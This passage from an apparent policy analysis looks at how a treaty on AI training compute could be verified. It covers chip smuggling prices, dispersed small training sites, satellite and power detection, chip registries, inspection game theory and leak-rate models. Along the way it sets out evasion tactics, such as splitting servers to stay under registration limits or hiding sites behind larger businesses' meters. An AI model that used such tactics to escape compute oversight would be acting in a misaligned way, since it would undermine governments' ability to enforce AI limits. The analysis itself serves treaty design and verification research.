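Prices inside and outside China then moved in opposite directions. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers offered thousands of B300 chips originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. The international rental price for a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November. In Shenzhen, the asking price for a server rose from $2.8 million to as much as $3.4 million during November. A stronger barrier between the two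 markets would produce this pattern, because it would leave spare chips outside China and unmet demand inside. But the pattern is only weak evidence of the rule's effect, since prices in Shenzhen had already been rising for months.

### Differences under a worldwide chip registry

Prices in the Chinese market are an imperfect guide to what someone evading a worldwide chip registry would pay, because most buyers there break American law but not Chinese law. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, which is why sellers can advertise and reporters can ask them for prices. The Chinese government has no wish to enforce America's export ban, though Caijing warns that Chinese brokers who help bring in smuggled servers risk prosecution for smuggling. Under a registry that every major government enforced, both buyers and sellers could face prosecution at home. Sellers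 would charge more for that risk and would have to trust each customer not to report them.

Smuggled chips now enter the market through lawful sales to buyers in countries where those sales are allowed. If every factory registered its chips, an evader would have to get older chips that nobody had traced or chips from someone who was supposed to account for them. Neither source is likely to provide hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

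Chinese companies bid up prices because they can earn the money back by selling AI services. Under a strict treaty, the owner of unregistered chips could not sell such services openly, so an evader might have few competitors for whatever hardware was available.

Many evaders would also need very few chips. Rahman's simulated run at 10^25 FLOP uses 544 H100-equivalents across 34 sites, about 0.1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The 10^26 run uses 75,000, almost a sixth of that total. An evader could probably buy the chips for the smaller run without affecting the market price, but would compete with every other buyer for the larger one.

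A B300 server has 2,304 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, above the 1,280 gigabytes at which MIRI's amended treaty would require registration. To avoid registration, an evader would have to divide each server between sites or buy older chips, so the price multiples for whole B300 servers may not apply to the hardware it would want.

Under the EU AI Act and SB 53, a developer who plans to understate its training compute may not have to pay a premium for hardware, because it can buy the hardware openly. A government with its own chip factories could avoid the market by not recording some of the chips they make. The premium matters most to a private evader, or a state without chip factories, that wants to break a treaty with a very low limit. Even then, the premium may be affordable, because the two small sites that reach 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $10 million at six times the ordinary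 price.

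## What many small sites cost to run and what they reveal

An evader who has bought the chips still has to house, power, cool and repair them. Splitting them among many sites makes each building harder to notice, but every site adds a lease, a power account and more people who have seen the equipment. Each of these is an exposure point, meaning a site, person, purchase or contract through which someone could discover the training. Dispersal therefore makes the training harder to discover by searching for buildings, but easier to discover by talking to workers and reading accounts.

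### How size affects detection

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory concluded that a verifier could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was deliberately hiding them. Facilities of that size draw about 10 megawatts. Detection becomes much harder at 1,000 H100-equivalents and harder still at 100.

The main outward sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, about 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so cooling towers beside such a small building look unusual. Smaller facilities use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings.

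| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Known data centers above this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

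The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four cases are too few to locate the limit of satellite detection. A program that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. A perfect score on real data centers also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake, which matters when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are less confident about an evader who actively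 conceals a facility, and think nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, of which the United States has at least 137. A load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among those of millions of shops, warehouses and telephone exchanges. An evader could also generate its own power, which would leave the utility with no record of the load.

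The sites in Rahman's simulation are smaller than any that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100, while Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow about 1.5, including servers and network switches. A site with 16 chips would therefore draw roughly 20 kilowatts, or 30 with cooling. Rahman considers such sites undetectable by thermal and electrical means. That is plausible for commercial premises but less so for a house, because 30 kilowatts around the clock is about 25 times what an average American home uses.

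Dispersal also creates a signal that a single cluster doesn't, because separate sites have to exchange updates over the internet rather than over an internal network that outsiders can't see. But Rahman finds that a run of 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, which is below the average American upload speed. The traffic is encrypted, and the evader can vary its timing without slowing the training. Rahman thinks the evader has the advantage over anyone trying to detect this traffic, though nobody has properly tested detection methods.

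An evader who only has to hide from satellites has little reason to use very small sites. A single cluster of about 420 H100s would match the quality of Rahman's 4,706-site run while drawing around half a megawatt, and Clymer's program missed both data centers of that size. Sites of 16 chips instead protect against an inspector or a registry that treats 17 H100s as a violation.

### Chips without a known owner

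A verifier can also start from the chips and track where each one went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

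Researchers may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the world's chips, or 3 million, though it limited its search to large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

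That limit is too high to constrain most of the runs in this comparison. Rahman's 34-site run uses 544 chips, equal to about one in 8,000 of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace. Even the 4,706-site run uses only about 75,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the untraced total. Chip accounting with gaps this large could reveal a national program but not a private evader.

Chip accounting could improve quickly if governments tracked new chips. Nearly all of them pass through a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced processors, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this initial search to fail before the other parts of a treaty do, because a lower compute limit makes hidden facilities harder to find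 but doesn't make chips harder to track from the factory.

Chips could also report their own locations. Rahman describes a proposal in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay in each reply shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server. If an evader disconnected 32 chips, it would look like routine breakdowns, but disconnecting 75,000 would be suspicious.

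### The bills for a small site

Rahman's hardware prices leave out the cost of running a site. The table estimates that cost for 16 H100s over 740 days. Its prices are assumptions based on typical American conditions, so only the rough size of the figures is meaningful.

| | Small site | Share of a large data center |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $80,000 | $34,000 |
| Space, wiring, cooling equipment and security | $74,000 | $87,000 |
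| Internet connection | $4,000 | negligible |
| Installation and repairs | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $163,000 | $123,000 |

Electricity accounts for most of the difference. The estimate assumes that power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at a small site and 8 cents at a large data center, and that cooling adds 50% to power use at the small site but only 20% at the data center. Space is no more expensive at the small site, where rent is $2,000 a month and alterations cost $25,000. Professional data center space costs $180 per kilowatt a month, which includes backup power and other protection that the small site lacks.

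Running costs add about a fifth to the evader's hardware bill. They are about $5.5 million for 34 sites and $770 million for 4,706 sites. The second figure is probably too high, because the chips in that run seem to sit idle most of the time, waiting for the network, and would use less electricity then.

These costs barely affect the comparison with a lawful developer, who also pays for electricity and space. Dispersal is expensive mostly because it wastes so much compute. Including the site costs raises the cost of the 4,706-site run from about 180 to about 190 times that of an equally good single cluster, and the 34-site run stays just under five times. Even if every cost at the small sites were twice as high, the multiple for the 4,706-site run would rise only to about 220.

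### Repairs and installation

Meta had 419 failures while training Llama 3.1-405B, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 75,296 chips in 4,706 sites would have about 36 failures a day. The 544 chips in 34 sites would have 193 failures over 740 days.

Meta's repair team worked at one site, but an evader's technicians would have to travel between many. If each visit takes half a day, 36 failures a day would occupy 18 technicians, or about 25 allowing for weekends. Their wages would total about $5 million over the run, which is trivial compared with $3.8 billion of hardware. The evader's greater problem is that 25 people would each learn the locations of many sites.

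However, not every failure needs a visit. Rahman calls Meta's 419 events hardware failures, while Teague and colleagues call them "unexpected interruptions", a broader term that includes faults a restart can fix. At the H100 replacement rate that Zeoli reported, only about 1,250 of the 75,296 chips would need replacing in 740 days, fewer than two a day. An evader could leave those chips broken and lose less than 2 percent of its computing power. A realistic range is therefore between two and 36 visits a day, and the evader can make fewer visits if it accepts more idle machines.

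Microsoft's Project Natick suggests that servers may even fail less often when left alone. It kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people who might knock or unplug something. A rented storeroom offers only the absence of people. The servers also had no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues point out that a sealed capsule doesn't help with faulty optical connections, a common problem in large AI clusters.

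Teague and colleagues concluded that repairs are the biggest obstacle to training a frontier model underwater, ahead of power or cooling. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, someone would constantly have to clean and reconnect cables. A wealthy state could install many spare connections instead, but training would take much longer. Construction would also attract attention, because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarine hulls, and the world has around 60 cable-laying ships, most of them trackable. They think an underground site or a disguised building on land is more likely.

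An evader with thousands of small sites would need far more people to install them than to maintain them. If two workers can prepare one site in a week, including the wiring, cooling and testing, opening 4,706 sites in three months would take more than 700 workers. The 25 technicians who could maintain the finished network would need over seven years to install it. The evader could start training with the first sites and add others later, but the later sites would contribute less to the run.

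| | 2 sites (10^24 FLOP) | 34 sites (10^25) | 4,706 sites (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 544 | 75,296 |
| Leases, power accounts and internet accounts | 6 | 102 | 14,118 |
| Weeks of work for one two-person installation team | 2 | 34 | 4,706 |
| Failures in 740 days, at Meta's rate | 11 | 193 | 26,700 |
| Chips needing replacement | under 1 | 9 | 1,250 |

Two people could run the smallest operation in this table without telling anyone else. A handful could run the middle one. The largest would need hundreds of workers, and their employer probably could not keep the purpose of so many identical rooms secret from all of them.

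### What workers and records can reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and most of it still needs years of development. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A treaty could introduce these sooner because governments already use them in other fields. Baker and colleagues warn that it is unclear how well these three methods would work, and that whistleblowing in particular "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices".

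Spreading training across many small sites increases the number of people who see part of the operation and makes their loyalty harder to maintain. An evader might trust the few researchers who know what the model is for, but it has less influence over an electrician or landlord who knows only that a small office uses as much power as 25 homes. These people don't know about the illegal training run, but they can still report something odd. A reward gives them a reason to do so, and the verifier can connect reports from different places.

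An informant's reward depends on the penalties the law sets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Under a similar scheme, California's $1 million maximum fine would give an informant at most $300,000. If the state could also confiscate the equipment, a 30 percent share of the hardware in a 34-site run would be worth about $9 million, enough to tempt a well-paid engineer. No existing AI law links rewards to confiscated hardware.

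Spreading computing across many small sites helps financial auditors because one organization usually pays for all of them. Ansari compares splitting a training run among cloud companies with "structuring", in which criminals divide a large sum into bank deposits too small for the bank to report. Banks look for a pattern across the deposits, and an auditor could similarly look for a company that rents dozens of small premises with unusually heavy power use. An evader could set up several companies to hide the pattern, but each would need its own bank account, directors and paperwork.

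Investigators have found very small purchases in public records. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips would fill three and a half of Rahman's sites, so an investigator can sometimes find purchases on the scale of a run at the treaty's limit. But these buyers published their contracts and were not hiding from their own government. An evader under a treaty would avoid leaving such records.

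Verifiers can also use challenge inspections, in which they demand access to an undeclared site at short notice. Each additional site is another place where an inspector might find something, and finding several sites is stronger evidence than finding one. An evader can pass off a single room with 16 H100s as lawful, but ten rooms with the same equipment and the same funder would be much harder to explain.

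A training run can survive the loss of one site, so inspectors need to use the first site they find to locate the rest. Payment records and repair staff may lead them to other sites more directly than internet traffic, which the evader can route through intermediate servers.

All these measures help least against the smallest run, which breaks the strictest rule. A 10^24 FLOP run takes two sites, six household-style contracts and perhaps two people, so a verifier would need a good chip registry or a lucky tip to find it. Mueller, whom Ansari presents as the strongest skeptic of compute governance, argues that regulating AI as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic. His argument is persuasive for a limit that two rooms of equipment can exceed, but much weaker for runs that need thousands of rooms.

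The same reasoning applies to the extreme case of using ordinary phones and computers instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that one frontier model would need 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Even a government that could compel so many people to take part could not do so secretly.

### When the evader is a state

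A company is subject to laws that someone else enforces, so its employees can go to the police, and a court can order its bank and landlord to hand over records. A state that breaks a treaty controls the police, the courts and often the electricity company. It can choose staff for their loyalty, isolate them and imprison anyone who talks. A whistleblower would probably have to leave the country before claiming a reward, and might have to leave relatives behind.

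A state can also avoid small sites by using military bases and other closed facilities, where large amounts of equipment and electricity attract no questions from neighbors. A few such places could hold tens of thousands of chips with fewer contracts and outsiders than a company would need for a few hundred. A verifier would then lose most of the advantage that a high site count gives.

Physical searches are harder too. Drones and aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. It can also withhold its electricity records. Satellites can observe sites without the state's permission, which is one reason Koopmanschap and Barten recommend them as a first filter for large facilities.

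A state can refuse a challenge inspection, but Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the state has something to hide, as the nuclear non-proliferation system does. States may still have honest reasons to refuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each side has to trust the other not to use inspections for espionage.

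Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's cooperation. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute. But the evidence they gather is harder to use, because a government that reveals how it found a hidden site may lose the source. Other countries may also doubt an accusation they cannot check.

Some evidence about state programs is public. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses the Chinese military's procurement documents. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. These documents were available because American export rules do not bind Chinese officials at home. If China had signed a treaty and meant to break it, it would have strong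 reason to stop publishing them.

### How much compute a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate of a state's hidden compute comes from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes Plan A, a policy the group recommends, in which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move existing chips to data centers that both sides can audit. The plan assumes that China will cheat if it can.

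According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving about 1.5 percent that a state might keep hidden. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead to most of the rest.

The project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, and it gives this range an 80 percent probability. The figure of 1.5 percent is just above that range, so it is close to a worst case.

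Both figures are far lower than the share of chips that outsiders cannot trace today. Epoch AI could not identify the owners of 22 percent, and the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for would be about 5 percent. The estimates measure different things, since an unidentified owner may not be hiding anything. The AI Futures Project also assumes that governments can demand records Epoch AI has never seen, so its estimate depends on close cooperation between two rivals. Friedman argues that monitoring cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leadership and relative power change. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and each other's initial declarations of compute. If a state left 5 percent of its chips out of its first declaration, good monitoring of the other 95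 percent would not reveal them.

A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot of compute. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 percent would be 200,000, enough to complete a run on the scale of the 2026 frontier, about 10^27 FLOP, in three months. These chips would fit in two to 20 facilities of the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out when a state is actively hiding them. Even the lower end of the range would therefore allow a state to complete a run that a private evader with small sites could not afford.

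In comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project argued that such a program would still progress slowly. It would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement. It would also struggle to use the best lawful AI systems for its research, because their use would be monitored under the treaty.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips instead, and thought espionage would then have a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a hidden program. The critic added that the program would run out of hardware because most chips fail after about five years. The replacement rates Zeoli reported do not support this, since at less than 1 percent a year, more than 95 percent of the chips would still work after five years. A member of the *AI 2040* project replied that 100,000 hidden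 chips would give little advantage while lawful AI kept improving, but might give a large one if everyone else had stopped.

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about motives. The critic expected that governments afraid enough of AI to sign a strict treaty would also fear a secret program, and so would not start one. Another participant objected that each side could still gain power by building something slightly stronger than the treaty allowed, however dangerous it considered AI. Data on chips or buildings cannot settle this question, but the value of any detection system depends on the answer, because a state that does not want to cheat is easy to verify.

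The project estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a hidden program would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. It estimates that the agreement is five times as likely to have collapsed or seriously weakened by then.

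## Models of inspection and the probability of detection

The AI Futures Project's estimates of how often a hidden program would succeed are judgments, because nobody has measured how often verifiers catch illegal training. But economists and game theorists have used models to work out how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Two papers from November 2026 apply such models to AI agreements.

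### How much detection deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as weighing their gains against the expected punishment. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected punishment of $100, which deters an offense worth $50 but not one worth $150. In the notation of the first section, evasion is no longer worthwhile when *pF*, the probability of discovery times the punishment, exceeds the gain.

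If the law caps the punishment below the gain, even certain detection deters nobody. Enforcement also costs money, so a society that wants to minimize its total losses will tolerate some crime, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. By the same logic, a verifier needs only enough chance of detection to make evasion not worth the risk, and that chance may be far below 100%.

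Becker's offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. In the usual model of inspections, a violator who gets caught loses it. Let *G* be the evader's gain if nobody finds out and *B* its net loss if someone does. Evasion pays on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pB*, which means when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *B*)

Suppose a hidden model is worth $100 million to a company, which would lose the model and pay a $400 million fine if caught. The chance of detection needed to deter the company is then 100/500, or 20 percent. If the company could keep using the model after paying the fine, its net loss would be only $300 million, and the chance of detection would have to be 25 percent. Confiscating the model therefore adds to deterrence, but the authorities would have to find every copy.

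### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the probability of detection as given. In practice, the verifier decides how often to inspect, and an evader tries to anticipate that decision. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

The simplest version has one verifier and one possible evader. An inspection costs the verifier *K* and always finds a violation if there is one. An undetected violation does harm worth *R*, which is more than *K*. Each cell gives the verifier's payoff first and the evader's second.

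| | Evader complies | Evader trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier does not inspect | 0, 0 | −*R*, *G* |
| Verifier inspects | −*K*, 0 | −*K*, −*B* |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the verifier always inspected, the evader would comply and the inspections would waste money. If the verifier then stopped, the evader would cheat. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The verifier inspects with probability *G*/(*G* + *B*), the threshold derived above. The evader cheats with the probability *r* at which the verifier does equally well on average whether or not it inspects, so *K* = *rR* and *r* = *K*/*R*.

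If an inspection costs $5 million and a violation by the same company would do $250 million of harm, the verifier inspects 20 percent of the time and the company cheats 2 percent of the time. Doubling the company's loss to $800 million would cut the inspection rate to 11 percent but leave the cheating rate at 2 percent, because the verifier would respond by inspecting less. Cheaper inspections would reduce cheating, because the cheating rate *r* depends on the inspection cost *K*.

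The verifier can do better by announcing its policy. Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, and the idea is now called inspector leadership. Suppose the verifier publicly commits to inspecting 21 percent of the time. The company's expected payoff from cheating is then 0.79 × $100 million − 0.21 × $400 million, a loss of $5 million, so it complies. The verifier spends about $1 million on average. Without the announcement, inspections and undetected violations together would cost it $5 million.

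This works only if the commitment binds the verifier. Once everyone complies, inspections look like a waste, and a verifier free to cancel them would be tempted to. A treaty or statute can remove that temptation by fixing the number of inspections in advance. The verifier should announce the rate but keep the dates and addresses secret.

Timing matters when inspections are scarce. Melvin Dresher analyzed a verifier who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. With one inspection and two years, a verifier who always inspects in the first year leaves the second year free for cheating. If the verifier gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one, its best plan is to inspect in the first year with a probability of one-third and otherwise wait. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) generalized Dresher's game and found that a verifier who announces its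 plan should use the same random schedule. The other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A hidden training run is easier to catch than Dresher's violation because it continues for months and an inspection at any time could find it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a game of this kind to an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI development. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other never responds, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes the race. The gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but they show that an agreement could deter cheating even if most secret attempts would succeed.

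### Random inspections of small sites

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many inspections it would take to find a dispersed run in the United States. A site of 16 H100s with its own electricity meter would stand out, because few businesses use so much power at a constant rate. A careful evader would therefore hide each site behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the business must use at least five times as much power as the site, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts.

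If inspectors choose hosts at random, the number of visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site is

*k* = *J* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*S*)) / *d*

*J* is the number of possible hosts, *S* is the number of hidden sites and *d* is the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. The table assumes that every such visit succeeds and that inspectors have two years. The 95 percent figures are Parshall's, except the one in the first row, which comes from applying the formula to Rahman's two-site run. The last column uses the same formula with the 32 percent threshold from Gan's example.

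| Training run (FLOP) | Hidden sites | Inspections per year for a 95% chance | Inspections per year for a 32% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | about 91,000 | about 20,500 |
| 10^25 | 15 | 21,209 | about 3,000 |
| 10^26 | 298 | 1,172 | about 150 |
| 10^27 | 33,838 | 10 | 1 or 2 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. An inspectorate of that size would almost certainly find a run of 10^25 FLOP or more, and would have about a 45 percent chance of finding the two-site run. That chance could still be enough to deter an evader with payoffs like those in Gan's example, but a verifier who needed to find the run, rather than just deter it, would have to triple the number of visits.

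Faster internet connections help the evader avoid detection as well as train. In Parshall's modified version of Rahman's simulator, the 10^26 run needs 298 sites with links of 1 gigabit per second, compared with Rahman's 4,706 at a tenth of that speed. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost about $240 million instead of $3.8 billion. The verifier would need 1,172 inspections a year instead of about 75.

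These are favorable conditions for the inspector. If a visit to the right host succeeds only half the time, the number of visits doubles in most rows and almost triples for the two-site run, where inspectors have to return to places they have already checked. Parshall treats repeat visits as independent but warns that they probably are not, since a site well hidden from one inspector is likely to be well hidden from the next. If inspectors do not know what size of site to look for, finding a 10^25 run could take about 40,000 visits a year. The analysis excludes sites with their own generators. It also assumes that the government can trust its electricity data, so it cannot be used against a foreign state.

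### Combining the risks of a long, dispersed run

Random inspection is only one way to discover a run. The formula below comes from none of these papers. It is a simple construction for comparing the main kinds of risk:

*p* = 1 − exp(−(*uT* + *vST* + *wS*))

As before, *p* is the probability of discovery, *S* is the number of sites and *T* is the length of the run in years. The formula adds the three risks and assumes that each is constant and independent of the others.

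| Term | Kind of risk | If the run lasts twice as long with half the sites | Policies that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *uT* | Someone exposes the whole program, such as a senior researcher or a spy | Doubles | Whistleblower rewards and protection, interviews with staff, intelligence work, company audits |
| *vST* | Someone notices a site while it operates | Stays about the same | Random and challenge inspections, electricity monitoring |
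| *wS* | Someone notices a site being set up | Halves | Chip registries, checks on buyers, reports from installers and power companies |

The third column assumes half as many sites because, for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the length of a run cuts the number of sites by at least half.

Rahman argued that longer operations are easier to catch. Under the formula, this appears to hold for small runs but not for large ones. The next table illustrates why with invented rates: a risk of 5 percent a year for the whole program, 0.2 percent a year for each operating site and 0.3 percent for each new site. The site counts come from Rahman's two-year runs and from the six-month estimates in the section on training length.

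| Effective compute (FLOP) | Sites | Years | *uT* | *vST* | *wS* | Probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 2.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 10^24 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 2.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 10^25 | 270 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 67% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.03 | 0.10 | 19 | 14 | nearly 100% |

For the smallest run, finishing quickly is safer, because having two people keep the secret for two years adds more risk than setting up seven extra rooms. At 10^25 FLOP, a slower run is safer, because finishing quickly requires setting up 270 sites, which gives people many more chances to notice. If the number of sites (*S*) times the length of the run (*T*) stays constant, the risk is lowest when *uT* equals *wS*. At the rates assumed here, the safest length is about six months for the 10^24 run and two years for the 10^25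 run. Nobody has measured *u* or *w*, and different values would change both lengths.

Parshall's analysis gives a rough value for *v* under random inspections. With 30,000 visits a year to 235,000 possible hosts, each site has about a 13 percent chance of a visit every year, far higher than the invented 0.2 percent. A run with dozens of sites could not stay hidden for long at that rate. Without random inspections, *v* depends on whether neighbors or technicians happen to notice a site.

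Raising one of these terms may achieve little if the evader can switch to a route that avoids it. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of catching a rational violator is roughly the chance of catching one on the least well guarded route. For instance, checks on chip buyers would do little to catch a state that can conceal chips made in its own factories.

### Linked and independent sites

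The formula gives the chance that someone finds at least part of the run. At the invented rates, each of the 34 sites in the long 10^25 run has a 0.7 percent chance of discovery, and the chance that someone finds at least one of them is 21 percent. What happens after a discovery depends on how easily one site leads to the others.

If the sites have no visible connection and inspectors find one, the evader will probably lose only that site, about 3 percent of its computing power, and continue with the other 33. The overall chance of losing two or more is about 2.5 percent. If one site's records identify all the others, the evader has a 21 percent chance of losing everything. Linkage doesn't change the chance of a first discovery, but it greatly increases the resulting loss. In the inspection game, this raises *B* and so lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence.

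Most real networks would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each site that investigators find leads them to an average of 0.5 others. They will then find two sites in total, on average, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. If each site leads to an average of 0.9 others, they will find about ten. If the average is above one, the investigation can expose most of the network. A technician who repairs ten sites or a company that pays the rent on twenty could push the average above one. The evader can divide the work among separate teams and companies, but then more people know that something is being hidden.

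Similarity between sites can also help the evader. If every site uses the same disguise and it fools one inspector, it may fool all of them. Inspecting 34 sites would then be little more likely to reveal the evasion than inspecting one.

### Leaks from people who know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how fast secrets leak. The purpose was to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for so long. In the model, each person who knows has a small chance ε of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident. With *n* people, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

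1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − ε)^*n*))

Grimes estimated ε from three American scandals, assuming that each had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^−6 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^−6 |
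| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^−4 |

At the lowest rate, at most 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure, and at most 1,257 could keep it for ten.

A faked moon landing would therefore be hard to keep secret, but an evader needs far fewer people and far less time. Over 740 days, Grimes's lowest and highest rates imply a 0.02 to 1.2 percent chance that one of 25 technicians would expose the project. For 700 installers who all knew its purpose, the range is 0.6 to 27 percent. All three scandals also stayed secret for much longer than 740 days.

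The original paper mistakenly used a formula for constant risk even when the number of people changed, so some of its graphs showed the chance of exposure falling over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment by nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* of March 2016 adds up the risk year by year and leaves the results for a constant number of people unchanged. Those are the relevant results here, because an evader's installers still know what they saw after they leave, so the number of people who could talk does not fall when the building work ends.

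Critics had more serious objections to the leak rates. Another reader pointed out that three cases are too few to support a general rate, especially when one case's rate is more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had deliberately used the lowest.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which would make the estimated leak rates too high. Hagen also criticizes Grimes for counting an institution's whole staff, which lowers the estimates. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's total staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them had known about the program, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher, and 700 people would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing a two-year project. Since nobody knows how large either bias is, a verifier cannot use the model to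 decide how much to rely on leaks.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these scandals had been part of the conspiracy. Edward Snowden discovered the surveillance program through his work, and Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct by others in his FBI laboratory. People who come across a hidden training project without having agreed to keep it secret may be more dangerous to an evader than the project's own researchers.

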